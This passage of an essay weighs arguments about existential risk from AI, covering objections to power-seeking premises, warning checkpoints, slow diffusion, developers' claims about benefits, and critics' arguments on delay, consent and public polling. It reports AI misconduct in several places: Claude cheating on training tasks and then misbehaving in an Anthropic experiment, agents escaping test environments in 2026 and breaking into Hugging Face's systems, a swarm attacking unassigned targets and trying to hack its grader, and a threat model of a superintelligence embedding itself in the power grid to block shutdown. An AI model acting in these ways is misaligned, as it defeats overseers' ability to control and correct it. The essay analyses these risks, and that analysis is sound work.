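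Thorstad's most persuasive point is about shuffling the values assigned to different actions. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he avoided becoming one by luck. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her increases the number of orderings that favor harming her, without making him any more dangerous. MIRI's comparison with a lottery has the same flaw.

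Without the counting argument, the case for the premise depends on what training does. Thorstad thinks that even a superintelligence with imperfect moral learning would reliably conclude that shutting itself down was better than disempowering humanity. He may be right, but he also needs it to act on that conclusion, and pessimists doubt that it would.

He may also be asking for more than the argument requires. Carlsmith's premise is that *some* misaligned systems would seek power on a dangerous scale, and a single success could be enough. Likewise, very few people have tried to conquer the world, but others still had to stop them.

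### Predicting behavior from first principles

Amodei objects to predicting from general principles what a future AI would do. By his account, pessimists expect a model to learn in training that power helps with most tasks, and then to seek power in the real world. He thinks they have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for a proof. In his experience, people who do not build AI systems every day badly underestimate how often "clean-sounding stories" turn out to be wrong.

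Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written about AI risk for years, found this infuriating. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls it a mixture of "it's complicated" and an appeal to authority. Häggström says that if working in a laboratory has taught Amodei that these predictions will fail in ways that favor humanity, Amodei owes everyone an explanation based on the AI systems themselves. He also calls it uncharitable to say that the theory predicts *inevitable* destruction.

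Another weakness of the appeal to authority is that Hubinger, who also works on AI systems every day at the same company, agreed with Coxon's warning.

But Amodei does give a substantive reason, which Häggström overlooks. The pessimists' story assumes a system that single-mindedly pursues a narrow goal, and Amodei says that Anthropic's researchers have found something much messier. A model first learns from a vast amount of human writing, which gives it a range of humanlike personas, or characters it can play. Later training seems mostly to select among these personas. It can also teach the model acceptable ways to do a task, so the model doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone.

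Some pessimists argue that single-mindedness is not an assumption, because it would emerge even in a system that wanted a hundred different things. Most of those wants would take few resources to satisfy, so nearly all the remaining resources would go to whichever want could never be fully satisfied. This would follow if the system were a perfect maximizer with at least one unlimited want, but Amodei denies that real models are much like that.

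Amodei's own account is still worrying, because a model could adopt a bad persona. He suggests that it might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or decide that humans deserve extermination for how they treat animals. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude cheated on its training tasks after being told not to, apparently concluded that it was a bad person and began to misbehave in other ways. The researchers fixed this by telling it that cheating was allowed. Hardly anyone would have predicted either the problem or the fix from first principles, which supports Amodei's point about prediction but also means that he cannot predict good behavior that way.

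He accepts this and holds a more moderate version of the pessimists' view. He thinks some of the strange behavior that emerges in training will be persistent and destructive, and that in a capable enough system it could threaten everyone. He calls misalignment "a real risk with a measurable probability" but denies that first principles show it to be inevitable or even probable.

### Warnings along the way

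In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay for the magazine *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2023) list three ways in which one species drives another extinct: competing for the same resources, hunting or overconsuming it, or changing the environment. They argue that AI cannot now do any of these by itself. Even a hostile superintelligence would need energy, chips and data centers, which people supply, so it would presumably want to keep people alive, much as we want to keep the plants that produce our oxygen.

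Humans would become dispensable only if machines could do everything that keeps AI running, including mining, shipping, building power plants, making chips and laying internet cables. Richards and colleagues expect this to take a long time because robotics advances more slowly than software. They call each major step a checkpoint, at which people could see the danger growing and intervene. Giving AI control of weapons of mass destruction would be another checkpoint, and a step worth preventing whether or not the AI was superintelligent.

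Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, separate the checkpoints before superintelligence from those after it. They think the later ones are nearly useless because a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into military networks and keep copies of itself in many places. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, once asked whether humans wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues answer that the system would have anticipated this and might have made itself part of the power grid, so that shutting it down would cause chaos.

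Part of this reply assumes what it needs to prove. Swoboda and colleagues infer from the definition of superintelligence that it could probably get resources without human help, but even a system that was brilliant at finance would need workers to produce a chip factory. It could hire them, as in Soares's story about the laboratories, but it would still depend on people for as long as it needed their labor.

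Their argument is stronger on the checkpoints before superintelligence. These work only if people recognize that they are about to build something dangerous and then agree not to build it. New abilities have often surprised developers, and competition gives each company a reason to play down the risk. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined it.

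The escapes from test environments in the summer of 2026 were a fairly clear warning, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic responded by calling for a slower pace, not a halt. Other checkpoints might not look like warnings. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario without a villain, robots take over most jobs because employing them is profitable, so the owners of each automated mine or port would probably see it as good news.

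The dependence argument also applies only to extinction. An AI that needed human workers would have a reason to keep them alive, but no reason to leave them in charge.

### How fast AI spreads

Electricity took decades to transform factories, partly because their owners had to redesign them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to follow the same pattern. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products, and the slow changes organizations make to use those products.

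Narayanan and Kapoor draw partly on about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these still rely on decades-old statistical methods, and safety is a major reason. A tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. They also point out that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but its use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

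In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project replied to Narayanan and Kapoor and defended the view that AI will move fast. The group also wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research. The group argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, but that the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Hospitals were slow to buy prediction tools, but in one survey 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. The users who matter most in *AI 2027* are governments, armies and AI companies, and an AI company can use its new model as soon as it exists.

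This last point weakens the objection most. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's benefits and risks to come mainly from its deployment. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026 were in a test environment, so the break-in didn't depend on a hospital or bank adopting them first.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since conceded, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), published by the Knight Institute at Columbia University, that human attackers can cause harm without waiting for organizations to slowly adopt AI. Their argument about misuse therefore depends on resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. For example, tools that find software flaws far faster than any human have been freely available for years, and defenders have used them to fix the flaws. An AI that escaped from its developer would not have to wait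 for adoption either, so slow diffusion would protect us from it no better than from a human attacker.

Their objection to the concept of superintelligence would, if correct, undermine more of the argument. They call the usual concept incoherent because intelligence is not a single quantity, and they say that power to change the world matters instead. They also predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because chance limits what anyone can achieve. The AI Futures Project accepts that there are limits but sees no reason for them to lie at the human level. The speed of the fastest human sprinter, for example, doesn't show how fast anything can move.

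### What nobody has observed

Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, and it has not happened. El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that its absence after 60 years is evidence against it. He criticizes both *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book, saying that nobody has observed any of the things their arguments require: sustained self-improvement, strategic awareness or lethal misalignment that resists correction.

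He overstates his opponents' claims by describing both works as asserting that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is conditional on somebody building superintelligence. *AI 2027* is a scenario, and it does not claim that everything it forecasts for 2027 will happen that year, as El Louadi and Ben Romdhane had themselves noted in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) summarizes the scenario as ending with the leading company having to choose between shutting its AI down and risking the loss of control.

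The lack of visible signs so far can still be evidence against the theory. How strong that evidence is depends on how likely we would have been to see signs by now if the theory were true. Suppose someone gives the theory a 30% chance. If a true theory had a 90% chance of producing visible signs by 2025, seeing none should reduce that 30% to about 4%. If it had only a 20% chance, the 30% should fall to about 26%. Computers were far too weak to do AI research for most of the 60 years, so the smaller reduction seems closer to the truth.

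El Louadi's two graphs support his argument less than he thinks. One shows AI improving smoothly, with no sudden acceleration, because it plots the performance that a formula predicts from the growth in computing power. The line would have been smooth however the models had actually performed. The other shows yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose almost fivefold. Those gains had to shrink because the best models were already scoring around 90% and the maximum is 100%.

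The events of 2026 have overtaken some of his claims:

| El Louadi's claim in November 2025 | How it stands in December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| AI shows no autonomous strategic behavior | Overtaken. A swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had given it and tried to hack its grader. |
| Progress depends entirely on resources that people control, with no sign of AI speeding it up | Largely overtaken. People still control the resources, but Amodei says AI is speeding up work on its successors. |
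| Every major new architecture came from human researchers | Unclear. Outsiders cannot easily check who, or what, thought of an idea inside a company. |
| No AI has sustained its own improvement without people | Still stands. |
| No AI has shown lethal misalignment that nobody can correct | Still stands. Nobody got hurt in the 2026 escapes. |

The claim about strategic behavior was already doubtful when he made it, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 had come out two months earlier. He also says that rates of catastrophic failure have fallen by orders of magnitude every year, but gives no source. That is hard to reconcile with the escapes, although failures can become less frequent while the worst ones become more severe.

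El Louadi concedes that data up to 2025 cannot rule out a later acceleration. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more carefully that researchers can study the intermediate steps without having seen the final one, provided they are open about the limits of that evidence. Gaps in testing are a reason to test more, but they do not show that a dangerous ability exists. Nobody would be left to report human extinction, so requiring researchers to observe the final step first would rule out any warning.

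### What each objection would establish

If Thorstad is right, the premise about seeking power loses its usual support. It could still be true, so the conclusion becomes less probable but is not ruled out. In the invented table, where the probabilities of six premises multiply to 16%, cutting that premise from 80% to 40% would reduce the total to 8%. Amodei's objection would also lower the probability for anyone who started near MIRI's 90%, but it doesn't justify a probability close to zero.

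The checkpoint argument mainly implies that extinction would come later. Extinction becomes less likely only if people act on the warnings, and the argument does little to rule out a takeover that leaves people alive. Slow diffusion would delay dangers that depend on AI spreading through the economy, but not dangers that begin inside an AI company. If El Louadi's argument is sound, catastrophe is less likely in the next few years, but the argument has little bearing on the decades after that.

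The risk from superintelligence would disappear altogether only if AI could not become much more capable than people in the ways that matter. Even then, people could use weaker AI to kill on a large scale, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to spend more on defenses.

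## Why developers say the benefits are worth the danger

Few people who run AI companies claim that objections like these remove the danger. They give three reasons for building AI anyway: its benefits would be enormous, it could save people who are dying now, and someone else would build it if they didn't, so it is better for a careful developer to do it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei writes that not building AI either "deprives humanity of benefits" or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers. These are separate claims, though people tend to treat them as one. Someone could expect AI to cure cancer but doubt that anyone else would build it if American companies stopped, or expect a disaster but think that China will build it regardless.

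### A century of biology in ten years

The best-known account of the benefits is Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). It defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works by itself for days or weeks, and can run laboratory equipment through a computer. The developer can run millions of copies of it, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and guesses that in 5 to 10 years it would deliver the progress in biology that people alone would make in 50 to 100.

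He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from roughly one major discovery a year, such as gene editing with CRISPR. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries could have come sooner. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it for general gene editing. Many also don't depend on one another, so a large number of virtual biologists could work on them at once. He concludes that AI could make such discoveries happen at least ten times faster.

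He is very skeptical that anyone could fit a century of progress into one year, because cells and animals develop at their own pace and experiments often have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

These are his main forecasts for the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives:

| Area | Forecast |
| --- | --- |
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections |
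| Cancer | Cases and deaths down by 95% or more, with some rare types perhaps remaining |
| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention, though existing damage may be very hard to reverse |
| Lifespan | Doubled, to about 150 years |
| Mental illness | Cures for most of it, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction |
| Poor countries | About half of the health benefits reach even the poorest; economies grow 20% a year in a "dream scenario" |

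Some of Amodei's predictions go beyond the trends he cites for them. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate they would fall by 64% in fifty years and 87% in a hundred, so to reach 95%, AI would have to do more than speed up a century of progress at the current rate. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to 75, but as Amodei concedes, that came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood. Reaching 150 would require slowing aging, which nobody has managed in people.

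He is less confident about poverty, because intelligence can't solve corruption and weak institutions the way it might solve a scientific problem. In his dream scenario, sub-Saharan Africa would go from about $2,000 per person to China's current level, about $13,000, in 5 to 10 years. At 20% annual growth, the region would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so it would come close to China's level only at the end of that period. He is least confident about politics. In 2024 he saw no strong reason to think that AI would favor democracy or peace, since it also helps with propaganda and surveillance.

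In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei writes that a drug candidate typically takes seven or eight years to get through American or European regulators. At that rate, a drug invented in the fifth year of powerful AI would reach patients in the twelfth or thirteenth. He responds that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and that regulators approved the COVID vaccines in nine months. He also wants regulators to prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some tests. That may well happen, but his timetable still depends on governments as well as on AI.

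The essay describes what the world might look like "if everything goes right". It therefore shows how large the benefits could be, but weighing them against a risk of extinction also requires knowing how likely they are. The benefits also justify the risk only if they depend on taking it. If weaker AI could find the same cures nearly as soon, the cures would be no reason to build superintelligence.

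Near the beginning, Amodei explains that Anthropic talks more about risks than benefits partly because market forces make many of the benefits seem inevitable, whereas people's choices can greatly change the risks. But if the benefits are coming anyway, they give Anthropic in particular little reason to build AI, and its reason would have to be that it makes AI safer.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

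Altman makes a similar promise with fewer details. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he writes that the gains from faster science and higher productivity "will be enormous". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They give human empowerment as the reason both to build AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

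In October Sam Altman told a *Politico* podcast that people should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits (Tangermann, 2026). He listed hacks, scams and other misuse, which are less severe than the article's headline, *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer*, suggests. He said he wouldn't give up the good that people will do with AI, which he thinks will be orders of magnitude greater, for a guarantee that none of these harms would happen.

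We accept trades like that all the time. Hardly anyone wants to ban telephones, even though they make fraud easier. But after a fraud, society can still catch the criminals, compensate the victims and change the rules. Extinction would leave no one to do any of this, so Altman's remark doesn't support accepting a chance of it.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the CBS program *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might help cure all disease, perhaps within a decade or so. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Knowing a protein's shape can help researchers design a drug, but they still have to test whether the drug works in people.

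### What AI has delivered so far

By the end of 2026, developers had much more than promises to support their claims about AI's benefits. In October, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its AI system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

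If that held up with real patients, about 33 more people in every hundred emergency cases would get the right diagnosis, and some of them would live because of it. But a diagnosis helps only if a treatment exists. Alzheimer's disease would still have no cure even if a system recognized every case, so the study is little evidence that the cures Amodei describes are near.

DeepMind's hurricane model, published in *Nature* in August 2026, is already in use. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, November 2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, and that the US National Hurricane Center ranks it among its best tools. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Michael Lowry, September 2026) compares the model with the center's official forecasts for the season up to September 6.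 The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days, and their strength about as well.

Getting an equally good hurricane forecast a day earlier gives people more time to leave the coast, and they already have that benefit. Weather suits AI unusually well, though, because there are decades of detailed records and every forecast can be checked within days. Biologists seldom have data that clean, and a trial of a drug against aging could take decades. The hurricane model is also a specialized program, so its success is weak evidence of what a country of geniuses could do.

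The mathematical results are better evidence. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof, which OpenAI (October 2026) published in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, also settles in every dimension the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle. In November AI helped produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, until then probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The same month OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the number of steps needed to multiply two large *n*-by-*n* matrices grows as *n* to the power 9/4. Decades of human work had brought the exponent from 3 down to about 2.37, as Andreas Maier (November 2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

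Amodei's 2024 definition of powerful AI includes the ability to prove unsolved theorems, and he thought such AI could come as early as 2026. The part of his forecast about theorems looks correct. Altman's prediction that 2026 would bring systems able to produce novel insights has also come true.

The limits on speed that Amodei himself describes matter least in mathematics. A proof doesn't need animal tests, clinical trials or regulatory approval, and a computer can check it. OpenAI had the local smoothing proof in Lean, a language for checking proofs, the day after finding it, whereas no laboratory could confirm a cancer cure that quickly. The proofs therefore make it more likely that the geniuses are close, but they don't show how quickly those geniuses could cure diseases. The absence of cures so far doesn't count against Amodei either, because if powerful AI arrived at the end of 2026,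 his medical forecasts would fall due between 2031 and 2036.

### People who would die waiting

Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei survived an early-stage cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He mentions both to explain why he feels the benefits are urgent as well as large. People who die before a cure arrives can't benefit from it, whereas a trip to Mars might be just as good in 2060 as in 2040.

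About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, then with each year of delay about 30 million people would die earlier than they otherwise would have. This is a good reason not to delay only if slowing AI also slows the cures and the delay saves fewer lives than are lost. Slowing AI might barely slow the cures if scientists kept the models they already had. And with about eight billion people alive, a one-year delay that cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average, more than the 30 million lost.

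Matthew Barnett, co-founder of Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate work, argues that the usual case for delaying advanced AI gives too little weight to people now alive. That case is common among effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. They argue that extinction would destroy nearly everything valuable that might happen over millions of years, whereas delay would only make a good future start slightly later. By this reasoning, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction justifies a long wait, and deaths during the wait barely affect the total value.

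Barnett thinks the argument that human extinction would mean the loss of the whole future works for asteroids but not for AI. A big enough asteroid would leave nobody behind, while AI systems that wiped us out would still exist and might build a civilization across the galaxy. If they were conscious and their lives went well, much of the future's value would survive. He compares this to one human generation replacing another. In his view, people who see extinction by AI as the loss of the whole future are mostly expressing a preference for their own species, which a strictly impartial utilitarian would not share.

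Barnett agrees that extinction would be terrible for everyone alive at the time. But most of those people will die of aging or disease anyway unless medicine improves dramatically, and AI may be their best chance of that. So delay has a large downside as well as a benefit from the person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. Barnett thinks going faster is better for people now alive if the risk of extinction is fairly low, for example below 15%, and developers take adequate safety measures. He accepts that delay would make sense if the risk were high, for example above 50%. Hinton's private estimate of more than 50% would therefore justify delay even by Barnett's standard.

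Barnett says that if someone stopped the development of a cancer cure and he then died of cancer, that person would have harmed him, even if they called it a forgone benefit. One reader replied that this is true only if developing the cure doesn't endanger other people, which is the point in dispute. Barnett acknowledges that his case depends largely on the risk being low.

Someone who holds the person-affecting view can ignore Barnett's claims about AI civilizations. On the impersonal view, which also counts future lives that our choices might prevent, his argument depends on those claims, and they are much weaker than the rest because nobody knows whether such systems would be conscious or what they would want. Barnett replies that an AI civilization could turn out better than ours as easily as worse, so we should suspend judgment.

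People alive today don't all have the same interests. A five-year delay might deprive an 85-year-old of everything AI medicine could offer, but a healthy 20-year-old would probably live to benefit from it and has more years to lose if things go wrong. Bostrom, who now compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, has done calculations of this kind.

### If others will build it anyway

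In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe is so simple that powerful AI almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power. In his view, others would build it nearly as fast if one company stopped, and authoritarian countries would continue even if every company in the democracies stopped. He saw no way to persuade those countries to stop, because the technology was so valuable and nobody could enforce an agreement.

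Amodei's alternative was to deny those countries advanced chips for a few years and use the lead to build AI more carefully. He thinks losing that lead would be disastrous. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. He thinks the odds of coming through safely are good if people act decisively and carefully.

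This explains why somebody will build AI. To show that Anthropic should, Amodei also has to show that a careful company makes the others more careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes one way this happens. When a recruit picks Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

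Amodei also admits the main difficulty, which is that a safety-minded company has the most influence on the others when it leads, but getting ahead also speeds up the whole field. So the argument holds only if Anthropic's good influence outweighs the extra speed and the company stays careful while competing for customers and investors. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record validates the strategy, though he says the company has made many mistakes. Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, disagreed. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because they would have to know how the industry would have developed without Anthropic.

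Even if Amodei is right about all of it, his argument doesn't show whether the benefits exceed the risk. Suppose a careless company's AI would have a 50% chance of killing everyone and a careful company's AI a 40% chance. If one of them is certain to build it, we should prefer the careful one. But 40% could still be far more than any benefit would justify, and if both companies could be stopped, the argument would be no reason to let either continue.

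The same reasoning applies to things with no benefits. Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would get the atomic bomb first, and they didn't have to believe that the bomb would be good for the world. One of them, Joseph Rotblat, left in 1944 because he learned that Germany had given up its bomb project and he no longer had a reason to build one.

The reason could weaken for AI too. In the summer of 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow frontier AI if necessary. *Fortune* (2026) reports that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among them, and that both companies endorsed the letter within hours. An American company can less easily say that its main rivals would carry on without it when they are asking for the same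 thing. It can still say so about China, and Amodei now relies most on that part of the argument when he rejects a pause.

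## Why critics say the benefits do not justify the risk

Critics reject the developers' case for several independent reasons. For example, some say that nobody may gamble with other people's lives, which could be true even if AI would deliver everything described in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Others say that AI will deliver much less than that, which would matter even if everyone on Earth had agreed to the gamble.

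### Sooner or later

Yudkowsky spent several years trying to bring about superintelligence as quickly as possible, and he still thinks it would be a tragedy if humanity never built it. He calls "now or never" a false dichotomy in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a page of the online supplement to his book with Soares. He argues that people can have the benefits later if they first learn how to build such a system safely. On this view, waiting only delays the benefits, whereas in a catastrophe we would lose them along with our lives.

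But, as Barnett stresses, people who die during the wait never receive the benefits. About 60 million people die each year, so about 600 million would die during a ten-year wait.

Building superintelligence sooner would not save everyone who would die during a delay, because some would die before it arrived and others before its cures reached them. Still, the postponement argument treats humanity as a single patient who can wait for treatment, when many actual people would die waiting. Those deaths are a large loss on the person-affecting view and a much smaller one on the impersonal view.

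The argument also depends on humanity surviving the wait. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has argued that so many other things threaten to wipe us out that AI's help against them is worth some risk from AI itself. This is a fair point, but its force depends on how big the other threats are. Suppose they have a 0.1% chance of killing everyone each decade, and superintelligence would remove them. Waiting ten years would then lower the total risk of extinction if it reduced the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points.

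### The people haste is meant to save

Yudkowsky also writes that delaying AI would cost the lives of people who are now dying, if it weren't for the fact that "superintelligence kills exactly the same people". A cancer patient would not benefit from faster AI development if the AI killed her before it could cure her.

This is true if catastrophe is nearly certain, but much less so if it is only possible. In an invented case, a 70-year-old woman has a disease that will kill her within five years. If companies hurry and nothing goes wrong, AI has a 50% chance of curing her in time. If they wait, ordinary medicine has a 10% chance. Any catastrophe caused by hurrying would come within the same five years.

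| Chance that hurrying causes a catastrophe | Her chance of surviving if companies hurry |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 45% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 10% |
| 95% | 2.5% |

She is better off waiting only if the chance of catastrophe is above 80%. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is, so their conclusion follows from their own estimate. But *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which just over half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. At 10%, hurrying would more than quadruple the woman's chance of survival. It would also reduce the chances of her healthy grandson, who would almost certainly have lived through those five years anyway. At that level of risk, AI would mostly kill people other than those it was meant to save.

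Yudkowsky seems to accept that his view on whether the benefits justify the risk depends on how dangerous superintelligence is. If you don't believe that superintelligence would kill us, he writes, "that's one thing", but he calls it madness to believe that it probably would and insist on gambling anyway.

Yudkowsky also thinks the sick have better options than I assumed with my invented 10%. He mentions gene therapy, cancer vaccines, specialized AI for medical research and brain preservation, or storing people's brains after death until medicine can revive them. Nobody has revived a preserved human brain, so most doctors would put little faith in brain preservation. But people who expect superintelligence to abolish aging are already counting on medicine far beyond ours, and Yudkowsky argues that an AI able to abolish aging could almost surely restore a well-preserved brain too.

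One critic says that, as far as he knows, nobody has asked the sick and dying or their families whether they want to put the families in severe danger for the chance of a cure.

### Whether anyone may take the risk for everyone

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares Sam Altman, deciding whether to release the then-upcoming GPT-5, to a taxi driver deciding whether to jump the gap in a rising drawbridge. You are in the taxi with your two closest relatives, and the driver asks if he should try. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse, and Häggström thinks the case for refusing is even stronger with AI. Unlike Altman, the driver asks the people he would put at risk. He also knows the odds, while nobody has reliable odds for a new AI model. The AI might do far more good than saving five minutes,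 but it might also kill eight billion people instead of four.

The comparison makes the gamble look worse than it is, because a cure for most diseases is worth far more than five minutes. Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery for a fatal condition is fairer in that respect. But surgeons need their patients' permission however good the odds are, so Häggström's complaint about consent still applies.

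Häggström finds one precedent for risking humanity's survival. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them looked into it and thought this very unlikely, but their report called further work on the subject "highly desirable". The test went ahead. Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's release of GPT-4. The company's 2023 report on the model concluded that it probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, and that more research was needed.

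Medicine's rule of informed consent would not work for advanced AI. Every patient can refuse an operation, but if each of eight billion people could veto a technology, one refusal could stop almost any large project. Häggström accepts that such a veto would have prevented most of the progress that made the world rich. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks that anything weaker than a veto should not be called informed consent, because people cannot opt out. So Häggström asks for collective consent, through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. *Full speed ahead!* gives Häggström's minimum for building superintelligence as consent from "a solid majority of the world's population".

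Governments have never met that standard for anything. They set speed limits knowing that higher limits lead to more deaths, and they license power plants whose smoke shortens lives. But each person's share of those risks is small, and most of the people who bear them also get to drive and use electricity. Voters who change their minds can elect someone who will lower the limit, but nobody could reverse an extinction.

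Nuclear weapons are a harder case for Häggström. Nine countries have them, and a large nuclear war could kill enormous numbers of people in countries that had no say in the matter. A defender of the AI companies could point out that the world already tolerates a catastrophic risk that most people never agreed to. But many people think the nuclear risk is wrong for exactly this reason, and the fact that countries get away with imposing it doesn't give them a right to.

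A ban on superintelligence would affect everyone too. If the majority imposed one, a dying man who would have taken the gamble would lose his chance without his consent. To defend his standard, Häggström needs to argue that endangering people requires their permission but failing to rescue them does not. Most of us believe something like this about surgeons, who need a patient's permission to operate but not to refuse. Barnett would disagree, since he thinks blocking a cure harms the people it would have saved.

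The consent argument also requires some estimate of the risk, because people need to give permission only when the risk is big enough to matter. Häggström would let the taxi driver try a maneuver with a one in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of a fatal crash, and people drive to work without asking their neighbors' permission. AI's developers can't easily say that their risk is too small to require consent, though, because Amodei put it at 10 to 25 percent in a 2023 interview that Häggström cites.

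### What people say when somebody asks

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter published on October 22, 2025, calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can do it safely and keep the result under control, and until the public strongly supports it. It is the open letter that has so far come closest to making consent a condition. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, among the early signatories. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed.

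The second condition, public support, would keep the prohibition in place even if scientists agreed that a superintelligence was safe. Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. But the statement gives no method for measuring scientific agreement or public support. If the conditions were never met, the prohibition would be permanent, and the benefits would be lost rather than postponed.

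The institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults with the statement. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" and its abilities, such as inventing new technologies and designing better AI systems. The description also mentioned that supporters promise enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. After reading it, 64% said that such AI should never be developed (30%) or should be developed only once people had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe.

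Of the same respondents, 67% said that solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66% said that the potential extinction of humanity was a good reason not to. At least 33% must have given both answers.

Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. Tegmark seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who supported the current unregulated development. This overstates the opposition, because in the same poll 16% wanted companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and another 16% had ambiguous views.

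Other polls asked different questions. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) is based on a survey that predates the statement. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) followed in June. Two more polls came in September, after Coxon resigned. Common Dreams reported one by Data for Progress on the Sanders-Casar proposal, and Labow (2026) described one by AP-NORC in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

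| Poll | Sample (US) | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | 1,509 adults | Do you favor a temporary pause on AI that can "outperform humans at most tasks" until regulations are stronger? | 67% in favor, 16% opposed, 17% not sure |
| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | How should superhuman AI be developed? | 64% never, or only once shown to be safe |
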